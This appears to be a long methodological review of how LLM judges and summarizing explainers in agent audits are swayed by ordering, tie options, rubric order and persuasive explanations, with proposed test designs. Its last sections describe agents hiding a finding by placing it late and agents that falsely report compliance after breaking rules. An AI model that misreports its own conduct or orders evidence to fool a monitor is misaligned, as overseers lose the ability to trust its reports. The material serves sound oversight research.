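Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges in over 150,000 evaluations and found that random variation could not explain the bias. Its direction varied between tasks even for the same judge. Text length had little effect, but judges were much less consistent when the candidates were close in quality. Part of that last result comes from the method, because Shi and colleagues estimated the quality gap from the same verdicts and counted inconsistent pairs as ties. Judges may still be inconsistent in audits, because the two versions of an explanation contain the same findings and are nearly equal in quality.

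*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows why testing a single order can never be enough. In its model, the log odds that the judge picks a given candidate are a + b when it comes first and a − b when it comes second, where a is the judge's preference for the candidate and b is its preference for the first slot. One order gives only one of these values, so it can't separate a from b. With both orders, a is half the sum of the two log odds and b is half their difference. In the invented results, the odds of picking the early version are 4 when it comes first and 0.54 when it comes second, so the early version multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and the first slot multiplies them by about 2.7. This split is only rough because it treats all the pairs as alike.

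### Which slot judges favour

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an influential 2023 study, reported that most judges favoured the first candidate, but newer results are much less uniform.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The researchers first made the summaries about the same length, because judges tended to prefer longer ones. Each judge then compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, once with the article before the summaries and once with it after them. Between 24% and 53% of forced choices flipped after a swap. For these, the table shows which slot each judge picked both times.

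| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Article last: first slot | Article last: second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when it came after them. In an audit where the judge also has the record, the explanation next to the record might have a similar advantage. The tester should therefore keep the record in the same place throughout, or test both layouts.

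The direction of position bias also depends on the judge. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. On average, judges picked the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of decisions and the second in 4.2%. GPT-5 favored the second slot, picking it in both orders 6.1% of the time and the first 1.0%. Qwen3-32B was almost balanced, at 4.9% for the first and 5.7% for the second, but it kept its verdict after the swap only 68.1% of the time, so a judge with little average lean can still be very inconsistent.

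In an experiment on summaries, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5's position bias was almost entirely towards the second slot. Of 908 comparisons in which its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much closer to neutral. GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary both times in 273 comparisons and the first both times in 27, but it favoured the first slot in PRIMEAPE. It also favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). A tester can't use a published direction to correct for a judge's bias, because the direction may be different in the audit.

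A judge with a low noise floor can still favor a candidate for its position, since a judge that always picked the first candidate would repeat its verdicts perfectly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges on chatbot answers and measured how far the first slot's win rate was from 50%. The distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which also repeated its own verdicts more reliably than any other judge, scoring 0.992 out of 1.

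### What a tie option changes

When the two candidates are versions of the same explanation, the correct answer is that they describe equally bad conduct. A forced choice doesn't allow that answer, so a judge that sees no difference still has to pick one and may do so by position. Zhang and colleagues also prove that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge sees no difference. An even split could come from a judge that finds every pair equal or from one whose firm preferences are evenly divided.

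A tie option solves this problem but creates a new kind of inconsistency, in which the judge declares a tie in one order and picks a winner in the other. Shi and colleagues count such a pair as leaning towards the slot that the judge picked. In the study of Guardian summaries, a tie option reduced outright reversals in seven of eight settings, but the total share of inconsistent pairs rose in six. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's share of inconsistent pairs rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. That 39.2% was made up of 12.8% in which it picked the same slot twice and 26.4% in which it declared a tie in only one order.

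DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever used the tie option, but its share of inconsistent pairs still rose from 53.2% to 69.8% with the article first. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because only about 4% of its verdicts changed when the researchers repeated identical prompts with the article last. Mentioning a tie seems to have changed how it chose between the summaries. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which reason before they answer, repeating identical prompts changed 11% to 15% of verdicts, so small differences between their results mean little.

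The tie option worked best when the judge first wrote an assessment of each summary and then compared them on one criterion at a time. Compared with criterion-by-criterion judging without ties or written assessments, this reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% in all eight settings. But the judges became consistent mostly by declaring ties. They declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. The study had no human ratings to show whether those ties were correct. An audit tester should include some pairs with a real difference, such as one version that omits the deletion log, to check that the judge doesn't call everything equal.

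Ties also change what counts as a good consistency score (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that ignores the content and picks each slot half the time will be consistent in 50% of pairs by chance. If it picks each slot 40% of the time and declares a tie in the other 20%, the figure is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 36%. With 80% ties and 10% for each slot, it is 66%. The tester should therefore report how many pairs had each outcome, along with the consistency score.

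Some systems pick a winner at random when the two orders disagree, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does. This is reasonable for a tournament, which needs a winner, but a tester should keep the disagreements because the swap test measures them. There may be many. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compared chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges with a tie option had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the best had 24.4%.

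### Scoring one explanation at a time

The simplest way to remove candidate order is to return to separate sessions, so that each prompt contains only one explanation. The judge can still give the first finding in that explanation more weight than the last, which is the effect the tester wants to measure.

The prompt may still contain a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes the possible scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of these lists matters, using six open-weight judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families.

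Balanced permutations controlled for the order of the scores. A scale from 1 to 5 gives ten orders: 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and the other three rotations, plus the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score appears twice in each place, so a judge that ignores the order should choose each place 20% of the time, whatever scores the texts deserve. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the option in the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first place, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect.

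The researchers rotated the list of criteria in the same way, which takes twice as many orders as there are criteria, so they used twelve orders for stories with six criteria and eight for summaries with four. They ran one significance test for each judge and criterion, and the criterion's position significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. If order had no effect, about three would have been significant by chance. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions was between 0.21 and 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B rated how engaging stories were, its scores were about half a point above its average for that criterion when the criterion came first, and a quarter of a point below when it came fourth.

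The effect of criterion order can be mistaken for extra weight on early findings. Suppose an explanation reports four faults and the rubric lists the matching criteria in the same order. If the judge deducts 2 points for the first fault and 1.5 for an equally serious last one, the difference could come from the order of the faults or the order of the criteria. The paired test avoids this ambiguity if the rubric stays the same while the finding moves. If software builds the rubric to follow the explanation, moving the finding also moves its criterion, and the test can't separate the two effects.

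Even when the early and late versions are judged with the same rubric, the order in which it lists the verdicts can change the gap between them. For example, a judge might pick the first option whenever it is undecided. Suppose that in 40 of 200 pairs, the early version convinces this judge that the agent should fail, and the late version leaves it undecided. If the prompt lists "pass" before "fail", the judge passes those 40 late versions and the gap is 20 percentage points, but if "fail" comes first, it fails them all and the gap disappears. A tester who used only one of these prompts would report either a large position bias or none, depending on the prompt.

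Asking about one criterion per prompt removes the effect of criterion order, but it may make the verdicts worse. In PRIMEAPE, separate prompts barely changed the judges' agreement with people when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also had to give reasons, separate prompts lowered the agreement score by an average of 3.0 points out of 100.

### A balanced design for one test

Suppose the audit's judge scores four criteria from 1 to 5, and the tester has 200 explanations, each with one version that puts the finding early and one that puts it late. The four criteria need eight orders and the five scores need ten. Combining these with the two positions of the finding gives 2 × 8 × 10 = 160 prompts for each explanation.

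| Design | Prompts per explanation | Prompts for 200 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Every balanced order of criteria and scores | 160 | 32,000 |
| Five random combinations of orders | 10 | 2,000 |
| One random combination of orders | 2 | 400 |

In the designs that use fewer prompts, the tester draws new combinations for each explanation but uses the same ones for its early and late versions, so the difference between the versions can't come from a difference in the rubric. Even a single combination per explanation prevents any one order from dominating the average, and it takes no more prompts than the original paired test. Extra combinations mainly reduce noise.

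Xu and colleagues' results support using only a few orders. Averaging over ten balanced orders of the scores improved agreement with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Reading the same order ten times gave only 8%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. But these figures describe agreement with people, so they don't show how many orders it takes to measure the gap between early and late findings. The tester could run the full design on ten explanations, which takes 1,600 prompts, and check whether the gap changes much from one order to another.

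A tester who still wants to compare the two versions side by side needs to run each of the eight criterion orders with both candidate orders, which takes 16 prompts per pair if the judge only picks a winner on each criterion.

The average over many orders is the best evidence of whether the judge generally gives early findings more weight. But the real audit will probably use one fixed rubric, and the gap under that rubric could be larger or smaller than the average. The tester should therefore also run all 200 pairs with the audit's own prompt, which takes another 400 prompts, and report that gap separately.

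## Testing the whole chain from record to verdict

Every explanation in the judge's tests contained the finding, and the explainer's tests stopped before anyone gave a verdict. In a real audit, the explainer has to include the finding and the judge has to act on it. A tester who has measured each stage separately still doesn't know how many late findings the whole audit will miss.

### How the two losses combine

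Suppose the explainer includes 90% of findings from early in the record and 70% of those from late in it. The judge flags a finding if that finding leads it to fail the agent. Of the included findings, the judge flags 95% of the early ones and 85% of the late ones.

| Source position | Explainer includes it | Judge flags it once included | Audit detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 95% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% |
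| Late | 70% | 85% | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% |

The audit misses 40.5% of late findings and 14.5% of early ones. This gap of 26 percentage points is wider than the gap at either stage.

The tester can split the gap by multiplying the difference at each stage by the average rate at the other:

coverage: (0.90 − 0.70) × (0.95 + 0.85)/2 = 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

weighting: (0.95 − 0.85) × (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

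So 18 points come from coverage and 8 from weighting. The formula uses averages because the benefit of repairing one stage depends on the state of the other. If the explainer included late findings as often as early ones and the judge stayed the same, detection of late findings would rise by 17 points, to 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Repairing only the judge would raise it by 7 points, to 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%. Repairing both would raise it by 26 points, 2 more than the sum of the separate gains, and the formula splits those 2 points equally between the stages.

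In this example the auditor should start with the explainer, because even a judge that flagged everything it read would detect only 70% of the late findings.

Multiplying rates from two separate experiments can give the wrong total. Suppose half of the late findings are blatant and half are subtle. The explainer includes 95% of the blatant ones and 45% of the subtle ones, an average of 70%. The judge flags 95% of the blatant ones and 75% of the subtle ones, an average of 85%. Multiplying the averages gives 59.5%, but the true detection rate is the average of 0.95 × 0.95 and 0.45 × 0.75, or 62%. The true rate is higher because most of the findings the explainer includes are blatant, and the judge flags those more often.

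Vague wording such as "adjusted database settings" can shift the total in the opposite direction, because the judge's tests used clear sentences about the event. To measure the total accurately, the tester has to run the judge on the explainer's own explanations.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of models that monitor agents, traces each missed decision to file selection, evidence presentation or model judgment. When an explainer uses tools to open the record, a tester can divide the chain into similar stages and multiply three rates: how often the explainer opens the event, how often it reports an event it has opened, and how often the judge flags a reported event.

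### Decision flips in summaries of company filings

The fullest test of such a chain comes from finance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested whether a model makes the same investment judgment from a summary as from the source. Their sources were 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of S&P 100 companies and 297 earnings-call transcripts. A compressor, which corresponds to the explainer, reduced each source to exactly 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length.

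A decision model, which corresponds to the judge, then gave the probabilities that the shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter ("bear"), gain more than 5% ("bull"), or do neither ("neutral"). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each did this three times for every text, and the researchers averaged the three readings.

They measured the damage in two ways. The flip rate is the share of sources for which the most probable outcome changes:

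Flip = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[v̂(cᵢ) ≠ v̂(sᵢ)]

Here N is the number of sources, v̂(sᵢ) is the most probable outcome after reading source i, and v̂(cᵢ) is the most probable outcome after reading its compressed version. The bracket counts as 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. The total variation distance also registers smaller shifts:

TVD = ½ · Σᵥ |p_c(v) − p_s(v)|

The sum runs over the three outcomes, and p_s and p_c are their probabilities after the source and after the summary. Suppose the probabilities of bear, neutral and bull are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after the source, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 after the summary. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, although the verdict is still bull. When an audit has only two verdicts, pass and fail, the distance is the absolute change in the probability of a fail.

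| What the decision model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A summary written in one pass | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Joined summaries of separate chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better supported of two such summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

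The top row shows the noise floor, which is how much verdicts change from rereading alone. One-pass summaries by GPT-5.4 mini changed the verdict on filings more than four times as often as rereading did, and the average distance rose from 0.050 to 0.153. Three other compressors also changed at least twice as many verdicts as rereading. Two methods that shorten a text by deleting its least informative words did worst, changing between 41% and 60% of verdicts.

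The 7.0% floor is an average across the two decision models. The spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that one changed about 3% of its verdicts on rereading and the other about 11%, so a tester needs to measure the floor for the judge that the audit will use.

The researchers did not manipulate position, so none of these flips is evidence of position bias. Every chunk of the filing contributed to the joined summaries, but they flipped about as many verdicts as the one-pass summaries, which suggests that covering a filing evenly is not enough to protect a verdict. In a smaller test with 150 documents, flips stayed well above the noise floor even when the summaries were 40 bullets long.

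When a verdict flips, the new one may be better. When Lee and colleagues tried their best method in a commercial forecasting product, its summaries predicted the ranking of share returns somewhat better than the original documents did. An unchanged verdict can be just as misleading. If the explainer omits step 53 and a judge reading the full record overlooks it too, both verdicts are "pass" and the case counts as a success in the flip rate. If the tester plants a finding, they know the right verdict and can score both readings against it.

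### Facts without their caveats

To find out what the summaries had lost, Lee and colleagues had a model split each source into single facts and label each one as headline, context, or boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how to read a headline fact, for example by showing that the rise came from a one-time sale. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the one-pass summaries. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter.

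The researchers then took the summaries that had flipped a verdict, added the missing context facts, and had the decision model read them again. For filings, this restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. As a control, they instead added the same number of boilerplate facts or random facts from the same filing, which restored the verdict in 16% to 19% of cases. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% with context and 19% to 27% with the controls. Missing context therefore caused some of the flips, but most remained after the researchers added it back.

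An audit tester can use the same add-back test. The tester collects explanations that omitted the deletion log and led the judge to pass the agent, adds one sentence about the log, and runs the judge again. In a control copy, the added sentence describes a routine step instead. If the judge fails the agent in 70% of the copies that mention the log and 10% of the control copies, the omission accounts for about 60 percentage points of the passes. For these same explanations, the tester can also measure how position affects the verdict by putting the sentence about the log at the beginning of one copy and at the end of another.

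An explanation can also mention an event but omit what makes it serious. "The agent switched off the deletion log" sounds like maintenance if the reader doesn't know that every deletion from the database had to be logged. A model that grades coverage may miss this omission. *FACTWASH* (2026) examines rewrites that turn hearsay into fact. A human labeller marked 20 of the notes a real system had written for its memory as misleading, and a model judge missed 14 of them. Its stated reason was usually that the core fact had survived, although the qualifier had not. A coverage checklist should therefore have separate entries for the event and the rule it broke.

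Some verdicts are about as reliable when the model reads a summary instead of the full text. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how relevant texts were to search queries, using either the full text or a summary of at most 80 or 120 tokens. On a 2019 collection, its agreement with human ratings was 0.582 for full texts and 0.583 for the shorter summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Relevance depends largely on the topic, which almost any summary preserves, but an audit verdict can depend on one step in 60, which a summary may omit.

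Even there, the verdicts shifted while the agreement rate stayed the same. GPT-4o rated 46.6% of the full texts irrelevant and 50.0% of the shorter summaries. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts varied far more. On a 2020 collection, it rated 54% of texts irrelevant when it read them in full, 30% from 80-token summaries and 63% from 120-token summaries. An audit tester should report the share of each verdict as well as the agreement rate.

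### Asking for context and comparing rival summaries

Lee and colleagues tested two remedies. One was a new prompt that told the compressor to keep any comparison, caveat or offsetting fact a point needed. It left summaries about the same length and lowered the flip rate on filings from 31.5% to 21.2%. The 95% interval for the reduction was 5.3 to 17.7 percentage points with Gemini as the decision model and 3.1 to 14.6 with Claude. On earnings calls, the rate fell only from 24.9% to 22.1%, which could have been due to chance.

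The new prompt also contained a notice that another model would decide from the bullets alone and an instruction to preserve the source's overall direction, so the experiment can't show which change helped. That instruction is risky in an audit because an explainer that has overlooked step 53 will assess the job as successful and may choose facts that convey this. The request for caveats and broken rules doesn't have that drawback.

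In the other remedy, Agentic Context Compression, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary with the new prompt, and an agent chooses between them. The agent looks for points where the summaries differ and checks at least four of them against the relevant passages in the source. It picks the summary that exaggerates less or, if they are about equal, the one that covers more of the important passages. The agent can't edit the summaries, because in early trials its edits tended to break the context that the prompt had preserved.

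In one source, an earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers said they could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, an American missile-defence programme. One summary presented Golden Dome as a main source of new growth. The agent chose the other summary, which kept the uncertainty and a warning about possible further problems in older programmes. The decision model's verdict was "neutral" for both the source and the chosen summary, but "bull" for the rejected one.

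Selecting between summaries in this way gave flip rates of 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. This was clearly better than one-pass summarizing for filings, but the improvement over the new prompt alone was not statistically significant for either decision model or either kind of source. In a further test with Gemini, the agent's choice led to fewer flips than a random choice between the same two summaries, by 2.0 points on filings (a difference that could be due to chance) and 3.7 points on calls. Most of the gain on filings therefore seems to come from the prompt.

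The comparison can also miss late findings, because the agent checks the source only where the summaries disagree. If both explainers neglect the end of the record and omit step 53, the agent won't check that step. Suppose each explainer omits 30% of late findings. If their omissions are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of these findings, but if they always omit the same ones, both will miss 30%. The tester should measure this overlap before relying on a second explainer.

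### Judges that also see the evidence

A judge that has the record can check the explanation against it and look for omissions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this access helps a judge find errors in a model's output. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answer looked careful, and a judge that saw it alone passed it three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it found a price range in one of them and flagged the answer.

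Giving three judges access to the source raised their balanced accuracy on a benchmark of factual claims from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the source than the cheapest did with it.

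Kumar and colleagues also found that checking against only the most relevant 11% of the source still caught 98% of the errors found with the whole source. This is limited reassurance for audits, because the relevant part was the text nearest the claims under review. If the explanation omits step 53, it contains no claim that would lead the judge to that step.

Extra material can also make a judge worse. Supplying a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. On news summaries, putting a correct reference summary beside the source removed 82% of the precision gained from the source. An audit explanation beside the record might have a similar effect, although it is the text under review rather than a second reference.

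More evidence doesn't always help a judge. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, gave a judge the complete server logs in addition to the transcript. The judge missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations as before and raised two more false alarms on 50 clean runs. A tester therefore can't assume that a judge with the record will correct the explainer's omissions.

A plausible explanation may even lead a judge to make less use of evidence it can see. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judges decided whether the answer was right, with or without an explanation supporting it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote both the explanations and the answers, 96 of which were wrong and 84 correct. The table gives averages for the 14 judges.

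| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The share of wrong answers that the judges rejected fell by 12.7 points when they saw a plain justification, and deliberate persuasion had no greater effect. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed nearly all of the damage.

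Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability from its leniency:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ · [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower c means it accepts more answers, whether correct or wrong. With the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ from 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judge-by-judge analysis also shows a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in ability.

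The content of the explanation caused the shift. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 much stricter. Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw a plausible explanation, though Luna was more easily misled on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average, but the effect varied between judges. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by 1.0.

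The experiment used images and didn't vary the order of anything, so it provides no direct evidence about position bias. It matters for audits because an explanation that describes an agent's good conduct is an argument for passing the agent, and Tu and colleagues found that well-written reasoning could mislead text judges too. If a judge given both the record and the explanation relies on the explanation, it may not search the end of the record.

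### How people decide from summaries

People also decide differently after reading a distorted summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* includes an experiment in which people read either product reviews or a model's summaries of them and said whether they would buy the products. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the 70 participants chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. In their replies to the paper's reviewers, the researchers add that people would pay 4.5% more after reading the summaries.

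The purchase result concerns positive framing, not position. The researchers chose summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, and did not compare different orders of the same content. The difference of 32 percentage points therefore shows how large an effect a badly distorted summary can have. The effect of an average summary would be smaller. In the published study, models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of summaries and favoured its beginning in 10.12%.

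A summary can change a text's framing without favouring its beginning. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the study, includes a review of a tablet that opens with praise and ends with the reviewer sending the tablet back. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the praise briefly and is mostly about the faults and the return. A classifier rated the review neutral and the summary negative.

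### A design that crosses both positions

To test the whole chain, the tester varies source position and explanation position independently, so that every combination occurs. The same experiment can include clean records and judges with different access to the evidence. For the database jobs, the conditions could be:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| The event | The agent switches off the deletion log, or leaves it on and deletes in small batches |
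| Source position | Step 10, step 31 or step 53 |
| Explanation position | As the explainer placed it, first, or last |
| What the judge reads | The explanation, the record, or both |

With 40 jobs, two kinds of event and three source positions, there are 240 records. If the explainer writes two explanations of each record, and the tester makes three versions of every explanation, the judge has 1,440 texts to assess. The judge reads each text three times with the record and three times without it, for 8,640 readings. Another 720 readings of the records alone bring the total to 9,360. The real number will be lower, because the tester can't move the event in an explanation that omits it. A pilot with ten jobs would need about a quarter as many readings.

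The tester should arrange the same self-contained sentences into three versions of each explanation: one in the explainer's own order, one with the finding first, and one with the finding last. The first version shows how the audit would perform in practice, and the other two show how much its performance depends on order.

Clean records need an inserted episode too. If only the bad records contained one, the explainer or judge could learn to react to the insertion rather than the misconduct. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with planted documents. Someone who knew which documents were planted could predict the broad type of case 72.9% of the time by counting them, compared with 54.3% for always guessing the most common type.

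In the same benchmark, a length limit could remove the planted evidence. Adding documents at the end and cutting the text at 15,872 tokens left 33.8% of the edited records with none of their planted documents. Inserting the documents at random places reduced this to 4.9%. An audit tester who needs the event to be late can't place it at random, so they should instead confirm that step 53 is still in every prompt.

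Source position can also affect a judge directly if it reads the record. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) moved a block of evidence through the prompts of five models, using filler to keep the total length constant, and found that the block's position affected how accurately the models checked claims. Having the judge read the record without an explanation measures this effect. If the judge also misses the event more often at step 53 than at step 10 in those readings, giving it the record will not fully compensate for a biased explainer.

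Here are invented results for the judge that reads only the explanation. They give the share of included findings that it flags, leaving out step 31 for brevity:

| Source position | Explainer's own order | Finding first | Finding last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 95% | 96% | 88% |
| Step 53 | 85% | 93% | 84% |

The 10-point gap in the explainer's own order is the weighting gap from the beginning of this section. When the finding appears at the same place in the explanation, the gap is 3 or 4 points, so most of it comes from explanations following the order of events. The rest may come from the explainer describing late events more vaguely. The findings it included at step 53 may also come from different jobs than those it included at step 10, so the tester should repeat the comparison using only jobs where the explainer included the finding at both steps.

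If every explanation put the finding first, the audit would detect 86.4% of early findings (0.90 × 0.96) and 65.1% of late ones (0.70 × 0.93). The gap would narrow only from 26 points to about 21, because reordering can't restore a finding that the explainer left out.

The judge should give its reason for failing an agent, and the tester should count a detection only if that reason is the planted event. Suppose that when the explanation omits the event, the judge still fails 5% of agents for some other reason. Counting every fail would raise the apparent detection rate to 0.855 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% for early findings and 0.595 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 61% for late ones. The increase is larger for late findings because the explainer omits more of them.

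A judge's miss rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge that reads only the explanation fails 78% of the agents that switched off the log and 10% of the clean ones. When it also reads the record, it fails 88% and 22%. Its miss rate has dropped by 10 points, but d′, calculated from the two fail rates, has fallen from 2.05 to 1.95. Adding the record has made the judge stricter but no better at telling bad agents from clean ones. The tester should also compare false alarms at each source position, since a judge that treats anything near the end of a record as suspect would seem good at catching late misconduct.

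The repeated readings give the noise floor for each judge and each kind of text. The tester can then count how often the verdict changes from fail to pass, and how often from pass to fail, when it is based on the explanation instead of the record. To calculate the uncertainty, the tester can resample the 40 jobs thousands of times, keeping all versions of a job together, much as Lee and colleagues resampled their documents.

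A human judge can't reread an explanation as if for the first time, and would notice two versions of the same case, so each reviewer should see only one version of each case, chosen at random. The noise floor is then the rate at which two reviewers disagree about an identical text. That rate is likely to be higher than one reviewer's own inconsistency, so a test with people needs more cases to detect the same effect.

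## Whether a writer can hide a finding by placing it late

In the database example, the explainer mentions the deletion log third of four because it recounts events in order. A writer that wanted the agent to pass could produce the same explanation on purpose. The argument that this would work depends on four premises holding in the same audit: the writer chooses the order, the judge gives late text less weight, the writer gains from a favourable verdict, and nobody checks the record. The writer may be a separate explainer or the agent itself, since many agents report on their own work.

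### The writer's choice of order

Models change the order of facts when given a reason to. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should choose a certain insurance plan. Each decision came with three favourable and three adverse facts in random order. Each configuration summarized the facts once under neutral instructions and once in a role, for example as an enrolment specialist whose employer wanted more families to join. It was never told to mislead anyone.

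Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact, and the researchers measured how often the favourable fact came first. When the models had a goal, this share rose for all 12 configurations, by 10.6 percentage points on average, or about one pair in nine. The rise ranged from 3.5 points for GPT-5.4 Mini, which could be due to chance, to 17.1 for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning on. The summaries still included 98.5% of the adverse facts, down from 99.6%, so a coverage check would have found little wrong.

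Only the neutral prompt included an instruction to use just the facts provided, which may account for some of the effect. Removing that instruction reduced the shift from 9.2 to 7.1 points for Qwen3 8B and from 8.5 to 5.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

Giannouris and colleagues also asked people which summary in a pair gave a better impression than the facts warranted. People chose the summary written with the goal in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the 25 pairs with the lowest. The scores combine order with wording, emphasis and other features, so these results don't show how much order alone misled people.

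But these writers had an explicit goal, and promotional writing normally starts with the benefits. An explainer told by an auditor to look for problems has no such goal. The auditor can also specify the order, or at least ask for even treatment. Adding an instruction not to omit, soften or amplify any fact reduced the shift to 4.3 points for Llama and slightly reversed it for Qwen.

### Whether late text counts for less

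*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) reports that some judges reverse a decision when the same evidence is reordered. But placing a finding late helps the writer only if the judge gives late text less weight. Most judges in the experiment with changed sentences had little early-position bias, and in other experiments judges gave late text more weight. A writer that put a damaging finding last without knowing how the judge weighs position could therefore get a worse verdict.

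Order may also matter less than other choices. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, the way the prompt framed a document's source changed Gemma 4's answers about four times as much as reading order did. An auditor who controls only the order of an explanation could therefore miss a larger influence on the verdict.

A judge can also consider the writer's motives. When an honest writer puts the worst problem first, the judge may reasonably treat a late finding as less serious. If the writer benefits from a passing verdict, late placement no longer suggests that the finding is minor, and a judge that knows this has reason to read the end more carefully.

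### What the writer gains

An independent explainer should gain nothing from a pass. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators avoid payments or other rewards that depend on what they find. A motive to hide a finding is more plausible in an agent that reports on its own work. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that accepts claims of success without examining the records rewards the agent for what it reports rather than what it did.

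Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, examined what agents report after breaking a rule. Their 97 scenarios take place in seven invented organizations, and in each one the agent can't finish its task without a violation, such as releasing a payment that lacks a second signature. They tested 12 open-weight models, with and without software that urged the agent to keep going. A model judge then sorted the final reports from 178 violations into five types:

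| What the final report does | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely reports compliance | 60 | 34% |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Discloses the violation and justifies it | 43 | 24% |
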